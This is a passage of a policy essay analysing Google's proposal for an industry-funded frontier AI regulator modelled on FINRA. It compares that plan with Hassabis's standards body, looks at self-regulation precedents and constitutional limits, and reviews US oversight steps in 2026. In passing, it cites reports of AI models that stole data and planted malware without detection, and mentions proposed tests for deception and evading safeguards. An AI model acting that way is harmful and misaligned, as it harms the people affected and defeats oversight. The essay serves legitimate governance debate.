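Under the first protection, companies would give auditors "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards, which summarize a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google wants to make audits consistent and reduce the risk that trade secrets leak. Standard documents would also make it easier for FARO to compare companies. But a company writes its own model cards. Aldine's might state that testers found no serious biological risk, while an internal message showed that the testers had asked for three more weeks and a manager had refused. An auditor who received only the standard documents would not see that message.

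*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes much further, calling for "deep, secure, and timely access to information and resources" and continuous assurance that responds to changing risks. Auditors could work on the company's computers at its premises, without taking copies away. This would protect trade secrets nearly as well as limiting auditors to a short list of documents, and it would let them follow up anything suspicious. A standard list would make a good minimum, but if auditors could see nothing else, the company would know in advance exactly what they wouldn't check.

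Companies would then get a chance to respond to the auditor's findings and present a plan for correcting them before the report becomes final. This would protect them against an auditor's mistakes and encourage quick repairs. If an auditor finds that too many employees can copy Aldine's model weights, the public is better off if Aldine fixes the problem that week than if it spends a year disputing the report. Google does not settle whether the final report would still mention the problem once Aldine has a plan to fix it. Recording the finding, the plan and the date of the repair would let FARO notice if Aldine had the same problem every year, and help it distinguish a careful company from a careless one that makes good plans.

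The last protection is that all final reports would go to FARO in confidence. Some secrecy is necessary because thieves could use a detailed description of a security weakness. But complete secrecy would prevent customers, investors, outside researchers and the companies' own employees from learning even whether a company had passed. They also could not tell whether the regulator was strict or lax. Google does not mention giving the reports to the supervising department, which would need them to do its job.

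The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, one of the bodies Google offers as a model, handles this better. It publishes reports on the audit firms it inspects, including faults in particular audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, then publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them. FARO could similarly publish each company's result, the scope of the audit and the number of serious findings, while withholding the technical details. Companies would still have a reason to fix problems quickly, and the public would have some idea of whether the system worked.

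### Voluntary audits and binding rules

Google is unclear about whether a company could refuse all this. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits voluntary. But in the white paper, Google says the organizations FARO is modeled on "write and enforce binding rules on their members", and that companies "would" become members once they have developed a frontier model.

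The bodies Google lists as models differ on whether membership is mandatory, so they don't show whether it would be for the proposed regulator. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities. A company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose between the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which have different rules. The American Medical Association is a voluntary society, and doctors can practice without joining it because state boards issue their licenses.

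Google probably has two stages in mind, since it places the voluntary procedural audits before national benchmarks are agreed and mentions required audits only afterwards. In the first stage, if Aldine has to join FARO and attest but may decline an audit, no independent party has to check its attestation. If joining is voluntary as well, the companies that most need checking can stay out.

Thomas considers compulsory membership the whole point of such a body. A company that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and then find it harder to raise money for its next model. A rule that binds both companies removes this disadvantage, but under a voluntary rule the careful company still faces it and also pays an audit fee.

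Voluntary audits can start without an act of Congress, and they let companies and auditors find out what works before a law fixes the details. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Google and five other companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

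A binding FARO would need a firmer legal basis. The June executive order cannot supply it, because a clause in the order bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Thomas wants Congress to pass a statute that makes membership compulsory and gives the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties. The agency's role is partly a constitutional matter, because American law limits how much public power Congress can give a private body. A statute could also protect members from antitrust claims when they agree on common safety rules. Google mentions the agency's veto but neither asks Congress to create FARO by statute nor proposes an antitrust exemption.

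### How Hassabis's plan differs

On 14 July, nineteen days after the white paper came out, Hassabis published a plan for a frontier AI standards body. Like FARO, the body would be modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from industry. People have understandably confused the two proposals. The Council on Foreign Relations article, for example, attributes a review of models up to 30 days before release to "Google's proposal". That review comes from Hassabis's essay, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* calls a personal manifesto. Under the white paper, only the government would see a model before release, and FARO would receive an attestation.

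| | Google's white paper, 25 June | Hassabis's essay, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Companies "would become" members after developing a frontier model; legal compulsion unclear | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US |
| Check before release | The company attests that it followed its own framework | Companies share the model up to 30 days before release for testing |
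| Power to stop a release | Not specified | Yes, at the later stage, if the model does not pass |
| Who examines what | Independent auditors examine procedures each year, and possibly models later | The body tests models with federal agencies and national laboratories, with help from outside auditors |
| Source of the tests | FARO, with federal experts, industry guidelines and outside standards | The body, consulting the companies at first and later using its own held-out tests |
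| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives; no majority specified | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives; Axios reports an independent majority, with industry and government also present |
| Dangerous abilities | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, biological and other high-risk abilities, with possible tests for deception and evading safeguards |
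| Slowing development | No provision | The body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier companies |
| Timetable | None | Operating within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios |

The required pass is the most important difference. At that stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body would test Aldine 3 itself, and a bad result would keep the model off the American market. Hassabis is also clearer than Google about when checks would move from voluntary to compulsory, which is once the assessment had proved "effective and robust". But he doesn't say who would decide this or by what measure, so a company that disliked the tests could keep arguing that they weren't robust yet.

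Held-out tests are tests that developers have not seen. A company that knows the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Aldine could teach its model to refuse the 200 biology questions in a published test, for example, and the model might still answer them if they were slightly reworded. Hassabis would begin with tests written in consultation with the companies, since they have most of the expertise, and expects the body to learn to write its own. Google wants FARO to keep a repository of benchmarks but does not discuss hiding any from the companies.

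Automated tests of hacking skill might take hours, but a trial with novices in a real laboratory could easily take longer than the 30-day maximum. The body would also need to retest a model when the company updated it. Hassabis proposes that companies work with the body on critical vulnerabilities discovered after release, but his proposal has no equivalent of the annual company audit in Google's paper. The two proposals would work well together, with testing before release and an audit of the company's conduct during the year.

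Google's white paper reserves no board seats for open-source developers. Such seats would give them a say in a testing requirement that would affect them differently from other developers. A company that runs its model on its own computers can release it, discover a problem and add a safeguard the next day. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded, so testers would have reason to be stricter. The large companies on the board might also welcome strict rules for free competitors.

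The power to coordinate a slowdown goes furthest beyond the white paper. If three companies each believed that the next generation of models would be hard to control, none would want to stop alone, because the other two would overtake it. A body they all belonged to could arrange for them to slow down together. Without legal protection, such an agreement might look like competitors conspiring to hold back products, which is one reason Thomas wants a statute. Hassabis would allow a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but does not specify who would decide, what evidence they would need or how they would deal with a company that kept going.

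Since then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have started work on their own standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported in September that it would also be modeled on FINRA. But the companies intend to set it up without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could write tests and run them on its members' models, but without legal authority it could neither force other companies to join nor keep a dangerous model off the market.

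## Whether an industry-funded regulator can be independent

Google defends FARO largely by citing precedents, but only some of the bodies it lists as models are industry-funded regulators that answer to a government agency with a veto. The bodies also differ in who chooses the board, whose money pays the staff and how soon the government can overrule a decision. FARO's independence would depend mostly on such details.

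Even a flawed FARO could improve on the current alternative, in which AI companies oversee themselves. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that the companies building the most powerful models also evaluate their safety and decide which failures matter and what the public learns about them. It mentioned one incident in which models stole data and another in which they planted malware, and nobody detected either at the time.

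### How FINRA works

FINRA grew out of a trade association that securities dealers founded in 1939, a year after Congress passed a law letting such associations register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It took its present name in 2007, after merging with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. In a brief to the Supreme Court, FINRA (2025) called itself a private corporation in a "centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". But firms can't trade securities for the public without joining, so FINRA's rules govern at least one side of nearly every securities transaction in the country, as Thomas notes.

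Brokerage firms elect some of FINRA's governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board itself, not the SEC, fills the public seats, which must outnumber the industry ones. The industry funds FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA also spends the fines it collects, which critics consider a conflict of interest.

A major FINRA rule change goes out for public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to or delete any FINRA rule at any time.

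FINRA examines its members, investigates them and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. One of its longest disputes has been with Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA filed a complaint in 2019, and in March 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices. The panel ordered more than $2.3 million in restitution and barred the firm. Alpine appealed to a higher panel inside FINRA. After that stage, a firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

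While the internal appeal was pending, FINRA decided that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop its misconduct. In April 2023 it began a faster proceeding to expel the firm. Under the rules at the time, expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. Alpine had already sued, arguing that a private body could not lawfully have such power.

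### The power grid and the auditors

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) started as a voluntary body whose members could ignore its standards. In August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards compulsory, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put NERC in charge of them the following year.

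CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, has proposed the grid model for AI. It suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' existing safety association. CEPA expects developers to prefer the status quo but eventually to accept self-regulation as the lesser of two evils. NERC's history suggests that an AI equivalent of the 2003 blackout might change their minds.

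Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It replaced a system in which accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB is much closer to a government agency than FINRA is.

| | FINRA | NERC | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Securities dealers, under a 1938 law | Electric utilities; FERC gave it legal powers in 2006 | Congress, in 2002 |
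| Who chooses the board | Member firms elect some governors; the board appoints the others | Representatives of the grid's users, owners and operators elect independent trustees | The SEC appoints all five members |
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Electricity suppliers, and through them their customers | Mostly listed companies and brokers |
| Who approves rules | The SEC, which can also rewrite them | FERC, which can order a new standard but cannot write it | The SEC |
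| Who hears appeals | An internal panel, the SEC, then a federal court | FERC, then a federal court | The SEC, then a federal court |

The PCAOB inspects auditors but gets only a little of its money from them. Listed companies pay in proportion to their market value, on the theory that their investors benefit from honest audits. Under a similar arrangement, FARO might charge the large businesses that buy access to frontier models. The developers would then have less financial influence, although they would presumably lower their prices or lose some sales.

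NERC keeps utility executives off its board, but industry teams draft its standards and industry representatives vote on them before the board does. FERC can send a bad standard back, but it has to wait for NERC to write a different one. Google proposes giving FARO's supervising agency a veto, which would let the agency stop a bad rule but not produce one that the industry doesn't want.

### The examples that don't fit

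The American Medical Association is a poor precedent, because state medical boards control who may practice. The association can expel a doctor for breaking its code of ethics, but expulsion doesn't stop the doctor from practicing. Most American doctors aren't members. No federal or state health authority approves the association's rules or appoints its leaders, so Google's description of it as "overseen by federal and state health authorities" is wrong in the sense relevant here.

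In 1979 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the American Medical Association to stop restricting advertising by doctors. The association had presented the restrictions as professional ethics, but the commission found that they limited competition. An AI standards body without a government supervisor could face a similar order if its safety rules happened to keep out cheaper rivals.

State bar associations, which are also on Google's list, vary. In many states, lawyers have to join the bar, and the state supreme court controls who may practice. In others, membership is voluntary and a separate body handles discipline.

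The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq write binding rules under the SEC's supervision, but both belong to profit-making companies that compete for listings. Similar competition among AI regulators would be dangerous for safety, because a developer could choose whichever regulator tested least. Google avoids this problem by proposing a single FARO, and its argument would be clearer if it didn't cite the exchanges.

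### What the Constitution allows

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help govern only if that body is subordinate to a federal agency that has authority over it and oversees its work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two disputes about coal.

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours that bound their smaller competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which regional boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

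The court applied the same reasoning in 2025 to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what carriers pay. Opponents complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The court answered that it was enough that nothing took effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". FARO's rules would probably survive on that basis if the supervising agency had to approve them.

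The law on enforcement is less settled. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let the rest of the proceeding continue. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped all of it. In a passage quoted by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), he wrote that FINRA "wields significant executive authority" when it investigates and prosecutes a company that must join it, and that only the president and the president's officers may exercise such authority.

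FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast expulsion before it takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the case went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell. On 23 April 2026 Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims, finding that it is a private body subordinate to the SEC. The remaining claim, that Alpine was entitled to a jury, must go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reported in March that another broker is pursuing a similar challenge in the Fourth Circuit.

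FINRA therefore keeps nearly all of its structure, but courts have disagreed about a newer body with a similar design. Congress set up the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in 2020 to police doping and track safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit held that the private authority, not the FTC, controls enforcement, because it can open investigations, impose fines and sue without the FTC's prior approval. The FTC can reverse a penalty afterwards, but the judges thought that came too late, partly because a company already facing penalties may prefer to settle. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law, reasoning that the FTC reviews sanctions and could write rules requiring the authority to get permission before it acts. In September 2026, petitions from both cases were pending before the Supreme Court.

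The board raises a separate question under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which by default requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, people who exercise significant federal power. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argued on 3 December that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. Howell rejected that argument for FINRA. If a higher court accepted it, AI companies could not each hold a seat on the board.

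Congress could avoid the objection by letting the government appoint most of FARO's directors. But in two cases about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, the Supreme Court treated a nominally private company as part of the government, partly because the government appointed most of its board. The more control the government has over who sits on FARO's board, the more likely courts are to treat FARO as an agency. Similarly, the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB's members as federal officers in a 2010 case, even though the law that created the PCAOB says it is not a government agency.

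### Writing FARO into law

Aldine, the imaginary developer whose biology test was too easy, plans to release a new model on Friday. FARO runs a harder test, finds that the model is dangerous and wants to stop the release. If FARO issues a binding order itself and the supervising agency can only review it weeks later, Aldine has a good argument against the order in the Fifth Circuit and perhaps elsewhere. That argument is much weaker if FARO sends its evidence to the agency on Wednesday and an agency official signs the order on Thursday.

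A statute that could survive the stricter courts would need at least these provisions:

- Congress would define which developers must join and which risks FARO may regulate, so that neither FARO nor the agency has unlimited discretion.
- The agency would approve FARO's rules and could rewrite them.
- No fine, suspension or blocked release would take effect until the agency had agreed to it, with a procedure fast enough for emergencies.
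- The agency could stop an investigation or order one, which would answer the Fifth Circuit's complaint that the FTC cannot overrule the horseracing authority's charging decisions.
- A company could appeal to the agency and then to a court, and could bring new evidence.

The last provision responds to a criticism of FINRA. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers who have challenged it, told Financial Planning that the SEC works from a record FINRA compiled, which makes the SEC's review "symbolic at best". *Between Contract and Command*, a law review article, argues that the SEC or a court should review severe penalties, such as expulsion, from scratch. An AI company has more lawyers than a small brokerage, but it would have the same difficulty if FARO chose which test results went into the record.

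Agency approval takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons for having FARO. Thomas wants small changes, such as an updated test, to take effect at once while the agency keeps the power to suspend them. FINRA has worked this way for years. But the Supreme Court's 2025 reasoning depends on the agency agreeing before anything takes effect, so Congress would be safer requiring quick agency approval even for small changes. That might delay an updated test by a few days.

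### The case for industry money

Google's argument has four premises:

1. The people who understand frontier models mostly work in the AI industry.
2. Government cannot pay enough to hire them.
3. A regulator with industry funding can.
4. A federal supervisor will stop the industry from abusing the arrangement.

Hardly anyone disputes that the ability to test frontier models has become concentrated in private companies. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy agree in their Council on Foreign Relations article. The dispute is over what the experts should decide. Suppose FARO's scientists find that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and that it also speeds up vaccine research. Measuring those effects takes expertise, but deciding whether the benefit justifies the risk is at least partly a judgment about values. *Regulatory Markets*,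 an article on alternatives to conventional AI regulation, argues more generally that many and perhaps most of the rules AI needs are choices about values.

Gondwe also worries about Google's wish for FARO's board to weigh safety against speed. If speed counts as a national goal, a regulator that wants to delay a model while it gathers evidence can look unpatriotic, and a company's release schedule becomes part of the national interest. FARO could continue to measure risk but let its supervising agency, which answers to elected officials, decide how much is acceptable. Google has not proposed that division, but its design does not rule it out.

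The claim about government pay is true of most of the civil service, but Congress has made exceptions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency that supervises national banks, charges those banks fees and sets its own pay scale. So the country could have industry funding and competitive salaries without a private regulator. Thomas partly answers this by arguing that rigid rules on hiring and management also keep experts away, and that much of what a regulator needs to know is unwritten and known only to people inside the labs. A private body could borrow those people more easily than an agency could, unless Congress loosened several sets of rules.

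Industry funding attracts the most criticism. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages paid a ratings agency to grade it, and could take the next bundle to a competitor if the grade was disappointing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

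The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator, had a similar problem in the same crisis. It was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could choose it over other regulators. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007. Washington Mutual, which it also supervised, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency. In both cases, the harm came from industry funding combined with companies' freedom to go elsewhere.

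This makes compulsory membership even more important than Thomas suggests. If every frontier developer has to pay one FARO, none of them can reward a lenient examiner with more business. The voluntary standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up lacks this protection, because a member that dislikes its test results can leave and stop paying fees. Even under compulsory membership, members with board seats could vote for a small budget, and an examiner might hope for a job at one of the labs.

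Whether federal supervision would prevent abuse is harder to say, and Google's premises are in tension here. If government lacks the experts to regulate frontier AI, it may also lack the experts to notice when FARO is doing it badly. The best reply is that checking FARO's work is easier than doing it. An agency with 30 good specialists could not run all the tests itself, but it could review FARO's tests, read its reasons and listen to outside critics. Under the Supreme Court's 2025 decision, however, an agency can satisfy the Constitution by approving whatever FARO sends it, so FARO could be lawful without anyone really supervising it.

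Supervision also depends on what the supervisors can see. According to the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, evaluators now get access to frontier models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The proposal calls for companies to commit to funding and access together for several years, including access to systems they use only internally. A company could then not punish a bad review by quietly withdrawing funding or access.

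FARO's secret findings raise a different problem, because the intelligence agencies would want control over them. If they got it, FARO could become a branch of the intelligence community without the usual protections. If FARO kept its distance, it might leave some dangerous abilities unexamined, and the government could first learn about them from an adversary. The Council on Foreign Relations piece suggests that a small group with security clearances use the agencies' knowledge to improve the tests, without the government writing them. It also calls for three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details of dangerous abilities.

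### Small and open-source developers

A regulator run by large companies may write rules that only large companies can afford. Thomas thinks this is less of a danger in AI than among small brokerages, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing and compliance adds little to that. His argument weakened when Anthropic disclosed how little computing some of its leading models had used. As training gets more efficient, a smaller company can reach the frontier, and a safety department of 40 people may be a serious expense for it.

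Hassabis's plan for a standards body, described earlier, would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and university researchers. The exemption would not protect a small company with a frontier model, or a developer that releases frontier weights for anyone to download. An incumbent that already monitors every user on its own servers could vote in good faith for a rule requiring all developers to do the same. That rule would in effect ban open weights, because developers cannot monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

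The Supreme Court's 1936 coal decision concerned almost exactly this problem of large producers setting terms for small ones. Agency approval would make such a rule lawful, but the agency would still need someone to tell it how the rule affects competitors. Public comment helps, and so would a board seat elected only by smaller members, as FINRA has.

### How such bodies have performed

The evidence on self-regulation is mixed, and researchers can rarely compare an industry with and without its regulator. One of the clearest failures involved FINRA's predecessor. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, which dealers then quoted in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Similar stocks on other exchanges showed no such pattern.

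Skipping the odd eighths kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when competition could have brought it down to 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares could lose an extra $125. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the dealers' association for failing to police its own members. It also made the association give the public a larger share of its board. The public majority that FINRA's defenders now cite came partly out of this scandal. Two outside professors were able to find the pattern because the prices were public. Outsiders couldn't check FARO's work in the same way, because the audit reports would be confidential.

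FINRA's record since then is harder to judge. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. A tougher regulator might have barred more of them. But the study can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, and FINRA publishes the records that made the research possible.

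PCAOB inspections seem to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The auditors were not randomly assigned, so differences between countries may explain part of the result, but the study still supports inspection by a body whose board the industry doesn't choose.

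The worst results come from a program without real enforcement. After the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, when the program did not yet require outside certification. After adjusting for companies' choice of whether to join, it found that plants whose owners took part released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. Companies may have used their membership as a substitute for cleaning up, and AI companies that sign a voluntary pledge could do the same.

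NERC's record shows that a regulator with compulsory standards can still go years without writing one that is needed. After a cold spell in 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners prepare better for winter, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse storm left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first compulsory cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the staff's recommendation. Frontier AI changes far faster than power plants do, so FARO's supervising agency should be able to set a deadline for a standard and write the standard itself if FARO misses the deadline.

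### Safeguards for the board, the money and the staff

Gondwe would require a public-interest majority on FARO's board, but a majority isn't enough. The Council on Foreign Relations piece mentions concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, where the public's representatives can gradually acquire interests that lead the board to act against the public's. A retired AI executive who holds shares in a former employer might count as independent under a loose definition. Congress could write a strict definition that excludes anyone who has recently worked for a member company or owns a stake in one.

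The regulator's independence also depends on who picks its independent directors. If the board picks them, as at FINRA, directors may choose people they find agreeable. If the supervising agency picks them, the industry has less influence and politicians have more. In 2021, a few months after a change of president, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman and invited applications for all five PCAOB board seats. Staggered fixed terms would make it harder for one administration to replace the whole board at once.

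Gondwe wants the funding to be required by law and administered by someone other than the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would go further by dividing up the work. AI companies could not fund any of the work of defining what "safe" means. The industry would pay for shared testing tools, and outside institutions such as RAND, a research organization with long experience of classified work, would carry out the evaluations alongside civil-rights groups. This would address the conflict of interest better than any rule about the board, but the proposal does not identify a source for the neutral money. If Congress has to provide it every year, a lobbyist who wants weak standards can try to get the budget cut.

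The movement of staff is the most awkward problem, because FARO would need people from the labs and many would want to go back. Thomas would lend company researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. This kind of movement has gone wrong at the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG used former and current PCAOB employees to learn which of its audits the inspectors planned to check, and some of its staff then revised the paperwork. KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC in 2019. A lab that hired a FARO examiner might learn the questions in a secret safety test and train its model on them.

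Gondwe would limit such moves by rule. Banning examiners from joining a member company for a year or two after they leave would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off some applicants, who might fear their knowledge would be out of date by the end. FARO could pay former examiners during the wait, and industry funding could easily cover the expense. It could also replace its secret tests whenever an examiner left.

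## What the US government has done since June 2026

The United States still has no FARO. Since June, federal officials have tried several other ways of overseeing frontier AI, which differ mainly in what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate. Suppose officials want Aldine, the imaginary developer, to hold back a new model for a month while they examine it:

- Under voluntary testing, officials ask Aldine for early access to the model, and Aldine can say no without breaking any law.
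- Under a non-binding public commitment, Aldine has promised in public to take certain precautions. Breaking the promise may hurt its reputation, but nobody can fine it for that alone.
- Under a self-regulatory body with legal force, Aldine has to obey rules that a private organization writes and a federal agency supervises, and it faces penalties if it doesn't.
- Under direct government restriction, an agency orders Aldine to withhold the model, and Aldine breaks the law if it releases it anyway.

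With compulsory membership, FARO would be a self-regulatory body with legal force. The government has used the other three forms of oversight, but FARO was only an internal plan when it became public in July.

### Voluntary testing and a forced shutdown

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up voluntary testing that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. An earlier draft had a limit of 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The developer and the government together select the "trusted partners" who get the model next. If a power company were selected, it could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had a similar model.

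The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. The White House text bases the tests on cyber capabilities alone, so the program would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, although FARO's remit would.

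In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises a different objection, that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests and that government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already do classified work for the government and do not depend on AI developers for money.

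Liu's suggestion weakens Google's case for industry funding because it offers a way to get outside expertise without hiring experts into the civil service or letting AI companies pay for them. But the centers would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

Later in June, the administration used export controls to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg reported this in an article that appeared in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology may legally count as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic probably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, which would explain why it switched the models off.

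OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified.

The action against Anthropic makes the voluntary program look less voluntary, because a company thinking of declining a government test now knows that officials can restrict its model under export law. The June order's clause against mandatory licensing does not apply to export law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action might affect companies' willingness to comply.

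Export controls can be imposed quickly, and they bind the company. But they are a poor tool for general safety because they restrict users by nationality, and an American criminal can attack a hospital as easily as a foreign one. FARO would not remove the government's export powers, but a public standard would at least let a developer anticipate their use.

### The Bessent plan

Complaints about these improvised interventions led the administration to consider a plan much closer to Google's proposal. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on FINRA. The regulator would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

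Bloomberg's sources said the plan would give Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Google's white paper reserves no role for banks. Including banks has some merit, because a bank that fears cyberattacks has a financial reason to want strict tests, and its vote could balance those of the AI companies. But banks would not be neutral, because they also finance AI companies and buy their products.

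The choice of the SEC is harder to defend. Google's three candidates for supervisor all have some connection to AI or national security. The SEC knows how to supervise a body like FINRA, but it has no particular expertise in hacking or virology. Congress gave it authority over securities markets, so it would almost certainly need a new law before it could keep an AI model off the market. Bloomberg could not establish how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would use.

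The timing helped Google. Hassabis had published his own plan three days earlier and was due in Washington the following week to lobby for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all praised the plan. But David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, took the opposite view. He blamed the success of Kimi K3, a newly released Chinese model, on America "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of AI models.

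The administration has since moved closer to what Sacks wanted. In August it chose voluntary testing, and in September Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. None of the measures it announced between August and early December created a regulator under the SEC, so the Bessent plan looks superseded for now. Officials could still return to it, because the agreement that Trump and the companies signed in September allows for later legislation.

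### A testing framework that stayed private

The June order gave officials until 1 August to decide how voluntary testing would work. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the measures the framework would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials discussed the framework with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was still no plan to publish the details. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI developers were unhappy.

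On 9 September, 28 organizations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have to keep some parts secret, but argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage small and open-source developers. They also want Congress to see the framework while it writes its own rules.

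Their distinction between the framework and its secret parts is sensible. The test questions have to stay secret, but publishing the procedure carries much less risk. A small developer also needs to know who will test its model, how long the tests take and whether it can appeal. In October, Liu was still asking for public criteria for trusted partners.

### The Joint Commitment

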